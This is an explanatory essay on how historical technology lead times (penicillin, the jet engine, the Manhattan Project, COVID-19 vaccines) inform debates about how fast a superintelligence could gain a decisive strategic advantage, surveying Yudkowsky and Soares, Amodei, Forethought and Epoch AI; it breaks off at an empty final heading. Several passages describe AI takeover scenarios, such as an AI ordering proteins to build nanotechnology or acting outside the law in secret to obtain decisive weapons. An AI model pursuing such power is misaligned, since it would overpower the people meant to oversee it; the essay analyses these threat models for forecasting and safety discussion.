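# Historical technology lead times in arguments about superintelligent takeoff

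## What a technology's lead time is and why it matters to the argument

A technology's lead time is the time from a stated starting point, such as a known principle or a decision to build, to a stated end point, such as a first working device or a decisive quantity in use. People who argue about superintelligence (an AI that exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task) use past lead times to estimate how fast such a system could produce a weapon or other technology that nobody else has. The usual examples, which people on opposite sides of the argument cite, are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the COVID-19 vaccines.

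A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage through new technology only if it, or whoever controls it, can invent, build and deploy that technology before others respond. The dispute is about whether that is possible. The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book (KatjaGrace, 2014), gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. More loosely, it is a lead in technology or power large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition. The size of the lead required depends on the era. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

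A decisive technology is one that could give its first holder such an advantage, or one that settled a conflict in the past. Historical cases have met only the second condition, which is much easier to meet. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, along with the resulting changes in the world.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that speed matters because advantage is relative. If military capability improves gradually, other states can run their own projects and keep rough parity. If they see early on where a project is heading, they can also threaten or attack it before it is complete. A long lead time therefore hurts the leader by giving rivals more time to copy the project or interfere with it. Katzke and Futerman are critics of a race to superintelligence. To show how dangerous the race would be, they grant that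 superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage.

A *lead*, as distinct from a lead time, is the gap between the front-runner and the next project. KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom puts past gaps at a few months to a few years, and Bostrom thinks a gap of that size gives a much larger advantage in a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) supposes that a nation thirty years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have taken over the world. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster during a takeoff, he reasons, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make its own bomb. Kokotajlo later wrote that the argument "made a big mistake",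 so it should not be given much weight. It still illustrates a very common way of arguing, which is to take a duration from human history, divide it by a speedup and treat the result as a forecast.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide, doubts that the gap would open at all. He writes that new technologies usually spread throughout the world or, in wartime, stay within one country or coalition. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely.

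A country or company could become dominant without a sudden invention. RAND describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which deployment and reinvestment widen an early lead until rivals can no longer catch up. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups some people under a "dominance doctrine", and they expect new weapons. They also expect AI to speed up the research, development and large-scale operation of military technology, so a weapon's lead time is central to their argument.

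### The four parts of a lead time

A lead time of fifteen years, for example, can include very different activities, and an AI would not speed them all up equally, so it helps to split a lead time into four parts.

Thinking time is time spent on theory, design, analysis and deciding what to try next. The British engineer Frank Whittle had the idea of using a gas turbine for jet propulsion. According to the University of Cambridge's *Sir Frank Whittle (1907-1996)*, he applied for his first patent on it in January 1930, seven years before tests of his prototype engines began.

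Experiment time is spent setting up, running and waiting for physical tests. According to the University of Cambridge's *Frank Whittle*, combustion problems dominated Whittle's jet engine tests from 1937 to 1941.

Production time is spent building plants and making enough of the product. For example, to grow penicillin mould in deep tanks, manufacturers had to devise new cooling systems, mixing equipment and an additive to stop the broth from foaming, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*.

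Institutional delay is the time taken up by funding, approval, secrecy, persuasion and regulation. For example, Howard Florey, whose Oxford team had turned penicillin into a drug, went to the United States in the summer of 1941 to interest American firms, but their heads did not support the plan until a meeting that December.

Now suppose that an AI thinks $s$ times faster than the people it replaces and changes nothing else. If thinking took up a fraction $f$ of the old lead time $T$, the new one is

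$$T_{\text{new}} = T\left(\frac{f}{s} + 1 - f\right).$$

If thinking takes up a fraction $f$ of a technology's lead time and becomes $s$ times faster, while the rest of the work takes as long as before, the compression factor (the old lead time divided by the new one) can never exceed $1/(1-f)$, however large $s$ becomes. With a mind a thousand times faster, a ten-year project that was half thinking still takes a little over five years, and one that was nine-tenths thinking takes just over one. A good part of the disagreement about superintelligence is therefore about the size of $f$.

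The formula assumes that each stage begins only after the previous one ends, but in real projects stages can overlap. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) represents medical research as a set of overlapping tracks with dated markers on each, rather than as a single line, because discovery research continues after human trials begin and policy work may start before the evidence is in. When stages overlap, which project planners call concurrency, speeding up one of them may save a lot of calendar time or none.

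It also assumes, more contentiously, that better thinking does not shorten the other three parts. Penicillin provides evidence on both sides. The American government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, that worked on yields increased them tenfold by adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of corn milling that it routinely tried in nearly all its fermentation work. A chemist with a good enough theory of mould metabolism might have chosen it without trial and error. But the best strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market, after a search that included soil samples from around the world, and it is hard to see how anyone could have deduced where to find it. The mould's growth in the tank is a fixed wait, a step whose length depends on physics, chemistry or biology and not on the skill of those waiting.

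Some periods don't fit neatly into any of the four parts. Alexander Fleming published his observation of penicillin in June 1929 with only a passing reference to its use in treatment, and the Oxford work did not begin in earnest until 1939. Some of that decade was neglect, which could be counted as thinking time because nearly everyone decided wrongly what to try next, and a more attentive mind might have eliminated it. But some of it was a wait for tools that other people were developing for other reasons. Fleming's assistants and the biochemist Harold Raistrick tried to purify penicillin and failed, and when the Oxford team succeeded, it relied partly on a newly discovered method of chromatography. I know of no way to work out from the dates how much of the decade was neglect and how much was waiting.

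### Where the clock starts and stops

Anyone who divides a lead time first has to choose its start and end points, and the choice can change the answer several-fold. The problem is best documented in medicine. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on the delay between health research and its use. Three separate studies had arrived at 17 years, but they had timed different things. One measured from original research to use in practice, another followed chains of publications about the care of newborns, and the third measured from the discovery of a drug to its sale. The first figure was a sum of durations from other studies, one of which gave a range of 6 to 13 years. When Morris and colleagues used that full range, the total became 17 to 23 years.

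The table gives a long and a short measure of lead time for each case. The dates for the jet engine's entry into service come from Gloucestershire County Council, the county where the aircraft's maker was based. They match those in the University of Cambridge's *A Simplified Chronology of Early Turbojet Development*.

| Case | Long clock | Short clock | Dates from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 15½ years: Fleming's observation (3 September 1928) to the first large deep-tank plant (1 March 1944) | 2 years 5 months: first US planning meeting (8 October 1941) to the same plant | American Chemical Society |
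| Jet engine (Britain) | 14½ years: Whittle's patent application (January 1930) to the Meteor fighter's first operations (27 July 1944) | 3 years 5 months: order for the Meteor (7 February 1941) to the same operations | University of Cambridge; Gloucestershire County Council |
| New drugs (US) | 28 years on average, range 11 to 67: enabling science to market | 7½ years: start of clinical testing to marketing approval | Morris and colleagues |

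The two figures for drugs come from different samples, so their ratio is only a rough guide. Even so, the lead times measured from the first glimpse of the principle are about four to more than six times as long as those measured from the decision to build. Both measures can be accurate, so people will choose the shorter one to show that determined people can move fast and the longer one to show that technology takes decades.

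A technology's lead time also has no neutral starting point. In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) call finding the start of the relevant research "always problematic" and note that the discovery work behind the Oxford COVID-19 vaccine began well before January 2020.

For the argument about superintelligence, lead time should be measured from what the AI already knows. If the AI is to build something whose principle is in the textbooks, the shorter lead time is the fair comparison. If it has to discover the principle first, the fair comparison is the longer lead time, including the idle decades, and one must then argue about how many of those decades a better mind would have skipped.

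The choice of end point matters just as much. The Oxford team's first patient, a policeman named Albert Alexander, received penicillin on 12 February 1941 and recovered remarkably within days, but died after the supply ran out. Penicillin was already a working product, but it took three more years to make enough to matter in a war: 2.3 million doses for the D-Day landing, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*. The lead time to an advantage over all opposition should be measured to this second kind of end point.

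### Reasoning from a class of past projects

One can estimate how long a new project will take by ignoring its details and asking how long similar projects took. Forecasters call those similar projects a reference class. The method is useful because people who plan from a project's details tend to leave out delays they cannot foresee. But the class must be a fair sample, and the new project must belong in it. It is doubtful that famous crash programmes meet either condition.

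Historical lead times come from technologies that succeeded. *Timing Technology*, an essay on why correct technological forecasts so seldom make anyone rich, describes how success stories overshadow a long list of predecessors who tried the same thing and failed. Its examples are commercial, such as virtual reality, which engineers foresaw in the 1950s, more than half a century before the computing power or the screens were adequate. Pioneers kept trying in the meantime. *Some examples of technology timelines* counts 34 countries that tried to obtain a nuclear bomb and 9 that succeeded, though this is not a failure rate for the engineering, because a government can drop a bomb programme for reasons unrelated to physics. Hanney and colleagues report that about 90% or more of vaccine candidates fail. After nationalising Whittle's jet engine company in 1944, the British government withdrew all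 support for two of his more advanced designs, which therefore have no lead time.

An average of finishing times leaves out projects that never finished, so it measures how long projects took *given that they worked*. But the argument about superintelligence depends on the chance that a project works by a certain date. Leaving out the failures makes crash programmes look quicker and more likely to succeed than they were. There may also be some bias the other way, because inventions that gave no trouble are less likely to become famous, but I would not expect it to cancel out the bias from omitting failures.

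The other problem is that these projects were all carried out by humans, who slept, travelled, and passed on skills in person. The Oxford biochemist Norman Heatley stayed behind in Peoria to share his expertise, and later spent several months with Merck's research staff, who learned the Oxford method of measuring penicillin from him. An AI could pass on that kind of know-how by copying itself, but it could not copy the fermentation tanks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly expects faster gains in mathematics and simulation than in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The total time a project took humans is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take an AI. The time each part took may be a better guide, provided we can tell which parts depended on the people being human.

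There are three main positions on what past lead times imply for a superintelligence. On one view, it would need weeks, or at most a year or two, to produce a decisive technology, because past projects were slowed by a lack of intelligence. On another, which Forethought shares, AI would fit about a century of technological progress into a decade. On the third, experiments, factories and institutions would keep the pace slow however clever the AI became. People who hold these views disagree about how much of past lead times was spent on thinking, and how many experiments better thinking could replace. They also disagree about whether adding researchers or running stages in parallel could shorten the remaining time, and how long it takes to go from one working device to enough of them to be decisive. Since the advantage is relative to rivals, they also need a view on how soon rivals would notice.

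## The view that a superintelligence would need weeks, or at most a year or two

People who expect a superintelligence to produce a decisive technology within weeks believe that past projects took years mainly because humans were doing the work. The best-known holders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. According to *We’d Lose*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book's sixth chapter takes up the objection that a decisive technological advantage would take a long time to develop. In steps, the argument for speed goes like this:

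1. Human projects were slow mainly because people think slowly, make mistakes and coordinate badly.
2. A superintelligence would think thousands of times faster, make fewer mistakes and share what it learned among its copies.
3. It would learn more from each observation, so it would need fewer experiments, and it would find quicker ways to run the rest.
4. It would consider routes that humans overlooked, and could choose one that avoided the slowest steps.
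5. The time humans took is therefore an upper bound on the time a superintelligence would need, and probably a very loose one.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that thinking is usually the slow part of research, citing the fact that most laboratories close at night. If instruments were the bottleneck, laboratories would keep them running while the researchers slept. Instruments are the bottleneck in particle physics and astronomy, where scientists schedule every minute of machine time, and Yudkowsky grants that thinking twice as fast would mostly just frustrate astronomers. But a closed laboratory is not always idle, because some work, such as growing cultures, continues overnight. Researchers also work with their hands, and an AI without robots could not do that work while they slept.

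### Thinking instead of experimenting

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to the book, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car would shorten the ride but not the hour in the shop. Unlike sceptics, they think a clever enough shopper could shorten that hour too.

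Proponents describe several ways a superintelligence could spend less time on experiments. It might realise that existing data already contain the answer. It might find a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. It might do several experiments at once and untangle the data afterwards, which makes sense if the extra analysis takes less time than running the experiments one by one. It might order a single bacterium with the genes to make all the drugs it needs, instead of ordering them from a laboratory one at a time. Or it might skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

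People already rely more on thinking and less on testing when tests are expensive. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast software developers, who release programs that don't quite work and then fix them, with space probe engineers, who have to get the design right before launch. But space engineers still do much of their checking by shaking, heating and freezing the hardware on the ground, so they run many of their experiments earlier rather than eliminating them.

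General relativity is a better example. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data during the solar eclipse of May 1919, after what Yudkowsky and Soares count as an eight-year wait. They argue that good reasoners didn't need to wait, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. The eight years presumably run from 1911, when Einstein calculated how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and got half the right value. He corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, before any astronomer had measured it. His reasoning did get ahead of experiment, although much older observations of Mercury helped him.

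Yudkowsky had earlier argued in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), that humans waste nearly all the data they collect. In it, the stars begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit of information per second. The first picture, of about four million bits, takes a month and a half to arrive. The second begins ten years later. By then, physicists have correctly guessed that the pictures show a world with five dimensions of space, and they work out most of its physics from a few more pictures. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame.

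The mathematics behind this is sound. One bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, so picking out one of $N$ equally likely hypotheses takes at least $\log_2 N$ bits. For a million hypotheses that is only 20 bits, and scientists usually need far more. But the data must bear on the question, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A film of a falling apple contains no information about which mould yields the most penicillin. He answers in the 2013 paper that a modern superintelligence would have much more than a webcam. He concedes that it might make slow progress if dropped into the thirteenth century with no knowledge of physics or chemistry, but he thinks this less plausible in a world that already has protein synthesis and vast stores of data.

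### How fast they expect it to go

The humans in Yudkowsky's story live in a simulation, and they take over their simulators' world in three of the simulators' days. They do half a billion years of thinking in that time, which makes them about sixty billion times faster than their simulators. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, also a supplement to the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times, three days would still hold about 82 years of thinking, but the story's timetable depends on a far larger speedup than the one Yudkowsky now relies on.

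The 2013 paper has a version set in the real world. An AI improves itself, which Yudkowsky was willing to believe could take anything from seconds to years. The AI then works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which delivered within 72 hours. It uses the proteins they send back to build molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom. Deliveries would still take up part of the time. If the AI needed ten rounds of proteins, each designed from the results of the one before, the deliveries alone would take a month.

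Yudkowsky also wrote that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, nanotechnology was likely to follow "very soon thereafter". In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, and molecular nanotechnology has not followed. This is evidence that structure prediction was not the main obstacle, but it is weaker evidence against his scenario as a whole, in which a superintelligence also designs the machines.

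By 2025 the forecast was less specific. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that developing nanotechnology mostly takes thinking and that the testing need not take very long. Critics dispute both claims. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation that tiny machines living on sunlight and air could multiply fast enough to black out the sky in under three days, and conclude that an AI could destroy all its rivals with a lead of "mere months". They add that their book's argument does not depend on this, because they think humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no such technology existed.

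According to *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018), the "fast takeoff" in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* covers only the AI's own improvement, which he thinks could take days or even hours. Inventing and building a weapon would take additional time. Bostrom's discussion of past technology races doesn't provide an estimate of that time, because he uses them to gauge how far apart rivals are, not how quickly they invent things. If takeoff lasts days and the next project is six months behind, the leader has the only superintelligence for nearly six months. Whether that is long enough depends on the lead time of whatever it tries to build. The critique also argues that Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff is circular, because each of his scenarios assumes that some crucial part of AI development is already fast.

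Some people who share the basic argument expect a slower pace. In a passage quoted in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, describes a vast population of superhuman AIs inventing technologies and building more capable successors. She expects molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light "a year or two into this process". In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything within a year, though they think this could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. Their multiplier for the speed of AI research already includes the time experiments take, so it measures how much faster research progresses rather than how fast the AIs think. At a multiplier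 of 100, AI systems would get through five to ten years of research on algorithms in 18 to 37 days, while rival companies in the scenario are three to nine months behind. These figures cover only research that runs on computers, and for factories *AI 2027* uses a comparison with wartime production.

### What the Manhattan Project and the vaccines contribute

Yudkowsky distrusts arguments from historical cases, including those that favour him. He accepts that past projects are a good guide to how long a new one will take when it closely resembles them, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. He complains that everyone chooses a different reference class for superintelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, the economist Robin Hanson chose the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a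 new world, none of which have come true.

Yudkowsky would rather identify what caused the old durations and adjust for whatever AI would change. Computer chips, for example, doubled in power about every eighteen months while humans were designing them. Minds running a million times faster would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, and he finds it very hard to believe that they would still need eighteen months for the next doubling. This is a good reason to expect a shorter time, but it doesn't establish how much shorter, and Yudkowsky admits that building new instruments takes longer than writing new software.

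Proponents of this view treat the Manhattan Project and the COVID-19 vaccines as showing the least that focus and money can achieve. The first man-made nuclear chain reaction was in Chicago in December 1942, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs less than three years later. The first COVID-19 vaccines were in use within a year of the virus's genome being published, although the groundwork was older. The people involved were no cleverer than their colleagues had been a few years before. Proponents argue that if ordinary humans can do that much by concentrating, a superintelligence that concentrated just as hard should do far better.

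Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA. Its planners allowed fifteen years and it took thirteen, a compression factor of only about 1.15. But the scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. An AI that kept improving its own tools might reach that stage much sooner.

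Crash programmes are awkward evidence for this view, though. The Manhattan Project had tens of thousands of workers, huge purpose-built plants and a government that cleared obstacles, and an AI cannot get any of these by thinking. If money and urgency had already removed most of the avoidable delay, a superintelligence would also have had less left to remove than in an ordinary project. And the atomic bomb may be unusual. Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on the *Critique*, calls nuclear weapons probably the best counterexample to his rule that worse versions of a technology usually come first. He attributes the jump to physics, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a large minimum amount of material.

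Human lead times are therefore an upper bound only if the AI has at least the workers, factories and permissions that the humans had. The bound also covers only what humans have already built. Nobody has built molecular nanotechnology, so it has no human lead time to use as a bound.

### How hard is the technology?

This point is central to the objection from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Its writers find it quite plausible that AI systems would leave human experts far behind soon after taking over AI research. They doubt that these extremely able AIs could then develop almost any technology within a couple of years, because that assumes a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding technology back. A nuclear weapon is much harder to develop than an axe, no matter who is doing it. They argue that people have thought a lot about how able the AIs will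 be, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

They propose a three-step procedure. The analyst first picks one technology and defines it concretely, for example as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The analyst then states explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many copies there are, how fast they run and what machines they can operate. Finally, the analyst estimates how much time or what resources those AIs would need, and can change the assumptions to see which ones affect the estimate.

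Epoch knows of only one public attempt, by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks. That result favours the fast view, at least for energy once the robots exist. Epoch also defends the general method with historical successes, which it admits to having selected. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed by calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. He was right about the physics, but his calculation didn't show how long it would take to build such a rocket.

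Nobody can predict what a superintelligence would think of, so Epoch AI suggests starting with something easier to model, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If those could build nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. But if the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed.

The fast view also has a reply: a superintelligence that wants an advantage does not need any particular technology. It needs only the quickest one that would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about engineering, where a thousand approaches can fail so long as one succeeds. Suppose there are $n$ possible decisive technologies, each with an independent chance $p$ of being achievable within a year. The chance that at least one of them is achievable is

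$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each of twenty candidates has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. The conclusion would hardly change if Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture a star's energy) turned out to take fifty years.

But the chances are not independent. Most of the candidates would need laboratories, unusual materials and mass production, so a delay in any of these would hold up many candidates at once. In the extreme case, where all twenty succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 5%. The candidates must also be powerful enough to overcome all opposition, which shortens the list. A defender of the fast view could answer Epoch with one worked example of a decisive technology, showing that every step, including the physical ones, fits into a year or two.

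## The view that a century of progress would take about a decade

Some people expect AI to speed up science about tenfold once it matches the best human researchers. Their view falls between those of people who expect a decisive technology within weeks and people who expect little change, but they have a separate argument for it. They think that experiments often have to follow one another at a certain pace, while almost any number of lines of research can go on side by side.

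The best-known statement of the view is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who worked in biology and neuroscience and now runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. The AI has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer, order materials and tell people which experiments to run. He guesses that it would make the next 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of being created.

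Amodei assumes that the AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed, which was roughly how fast AI systems read and wrote in 2024. Yudkowsky and Soares assume at least 10,000 times. If Amodei is right about what slows research down, the difference matters little, because a faster AI would spend more of its time waiting.

### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, hiring another pilot adds very little. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low. He wants people to ask the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he lists five things that could hold up even a very clever AI:

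1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead.
4. Constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
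5. Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy it takes to erase a bit of information.

Chaos limits foresight very strictly. Suppose a small measurement error $\varepsilon$ grows as $\varepsilon e^{kt}$, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecast then lasts until

$$t^* = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only $6.9/k$ to that time, and measuring a million times more precisely adds twice as much. But an inventor can often choose a design that behaves predictably, so chaos probably matters more for forecasting the weather than for building a weapon.

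The human constraints also apply differently to weapons. Amodei describes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. A government at war could skip many of the usual approvals, and so could an AI that ignored the law, although an AI working in secret might have trouble getting equipment. To the extent that approvals can be skipped, his estimate of a decade may be too long for the cases people worry about when they discuss a decisive strategic advantage.

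He expects most of the limits to loosen with time. An AI might develop cell-culture tests to replace experiments on live animals, or help build the bigger accelerator that physicists need. Progress would then be slowest at the beginning, when rivals would be closest behind.

### Why tenfold

Amodei reckons that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. Most of his examples are tools and techniques, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, and he gives four reasons:

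- The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than random search.
- Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. He says that biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing.
- Successful projects were often small ones that nobody expected much from, so huge budgets weren't what made the difference.
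- Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

These are good reasons to think that intelligence helps, but none of them leads to the number ten, which he calls a guess. His examples are all successes, and the people who made several discoveries may also have benefited from the money, equipment and students that their first discovery brought them.

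CRISPR is also a weaker example than he suggests. Biologists noticed repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in the 1980s but didn't learn until the 2000s that they were part of an immune system. They worked this out partly by comparing the DNA with virus genomes that others had sequenced in the meantime. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked some of that data, so better thinking could have saved only part of the 25 years.

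Still, the estimate has some room for error. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half doesn't speed up, biology as a whole would advance 5.5 times as fast, making 55 years of progress in ten.

### Why not a century in a year

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. Both would require at least a hundredfold speedup, so his objection is to how short a year is rather than to the speed itself.

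If a discovery takes $n$ rounds of experiments, each designed from the results of the one before and each lasting a time $L$, it will take at least $nL$ however many researchers work on it. Amodei thinks that a drug could be developed in about a year under good conditions, and that AI would need "a few tries". Three tries in a row would take about three years. A thousand drugs could be developed in parallel over that time, but any drug that needed all three tries would still take the full three years. Likewise, running a thousand other projects in parallel would not make a decisive technology arrive sooner.

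Someone who expects faster progress can reply that these numbers come from watching humans. A better experimenter might learn in one round what took people three, and Amodei accepts in a footnote that AI could choose its experiments better. That would cut the three years to one. To go much lower, the AI would have to shorten the round by finding a quicker test. Amodei accepts that this could also happen but expects it to take longer. Neither he nor his opponents have shown whether it would take weeks or years.

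He also assumes that AI will probably keep improving itself, but that this will make less difference outside AI than people imagine, because intelligence has diminishing returns. This is plausible when progress depends on waiting, such as for a mouse to grow old, but less convincing when it depends on choosing the right experiment, since a mind far beyond a Nobel Prize winner's might choose much better.

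Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines as an example of how fast medicine can move. He says regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have approved them in about two. He thinks trials are usually slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to measure a small benefit. When a product works very well, the benefit shows up sooner.

Cutting nine months to two would speed up an already very fast project by a factor of 4.5, but he doesn't say how he would save the other seven months. Forethought accounts for part of one of them. The American regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice of such meetings. But much of the remaining time went into the trials, in which volunteers had to receive their doses and enough of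 the unvaccinated ones had to catch the disease. Faster approval would also have depended more on changing the rules than on having cleverer scientists.

### Counting research effort

In Forethought's paper, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate the growth of research effort instead of counting discoveries. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, when they were writing, the computing power available for running AIs was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running an AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AIs each year, a growth rate of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth adds little to total research effort while AIs do little research, but it would add a great deal once AIs did as much as all human researchers combined, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity.

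To work out how much effort a century of progress in a decade would take, they use a standard model from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, the left-hand side is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. They set $\beta$ at 2.4, which means new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. With effort growing at 4% a year, technology improves by $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year.

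For progress to go ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over ten years, the total increase is about 620-fold.

In Forethought's conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the computing power they use to train AIs, and AI research effort grows fivefold each year after parity. Over the decade, it grows about ten-million-fold, which the model converts into more than 300 years of progress. (One passage in the paper gives the figure as ten-billion-fold, but the growth rate and the paper's table both give ten million.) Ten million is about 16,000 times the required increase, so the forecast of AI growth could be much too high without changing the conclusion.

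The conclusion depends much more on whether thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace $S$ with $C^{0.7}P^{0.3}$, where $C$ is thinking and $P$ is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If $P$ doesn't grow, the required increase in thinking rises from about 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold, still far below ten million.

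But this formula assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, whereas the formula for a single project, $T(f/s + 1 - f)$, assumes that it can't. If 70% of a project is thinking, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only 3.3 times as fast. This 70% is a share of time and the earlier 70% is a share of spending, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but only the earlier formula allows unlimited acceleration.

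MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a scenario in which AIs quickly finish all the work that can be done in parallel, and progress then has to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. Growth in this scenario depends on the logarithm of research effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the old rate. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

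The case is even weaker than this suggests, because growth would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade. If effort rose fivefold each year, growth would average about 10.6%, and the decade would bring about 70 years of progress. That is still a huge acceleration, and it falls within Amodei's range.

### An average century and a single weapon

Amodei draws his main examples from biology and medicine, but Forethought expects some of the smallest speedups in drug development and high-energy particle physics. The two therefore reach similar figures from very different parts of science.

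MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation, even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a fair defence of their claim about average progress, but it doesn't show that any particular decisive technology would arrive quickly. Even if the world made a century of progress in a decade, a weapon that needed slow physical tests might arrive only a little earlier than it otherwise would have. They reply that AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on planning the best possible experiments, and that people would have strong reasons to build more laboratories. More laboratories would speed up tests that can run at the same time, but not tests that each depend on the result of the one before.

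To show how disorienting the pace could be, Forethought imagines all the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. The Manhattan Project would start in October 1926, and the United States would bomb Hiroshima three months later. The thought experiment illustrates how little time leaders would have to make decisions, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast for a new weapon. Meeting that schedule would also have required building the uranium plants ten times as fast.

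MacAskill and Moorhouse also allow for a lag of a few years between the growth in AI research and the speedup in technology. For their purposes, the lag only delays the start of the accelerated decade. But a rival project six months behind would have plenty of time to catch up during it.

### Amodei's view in 2026

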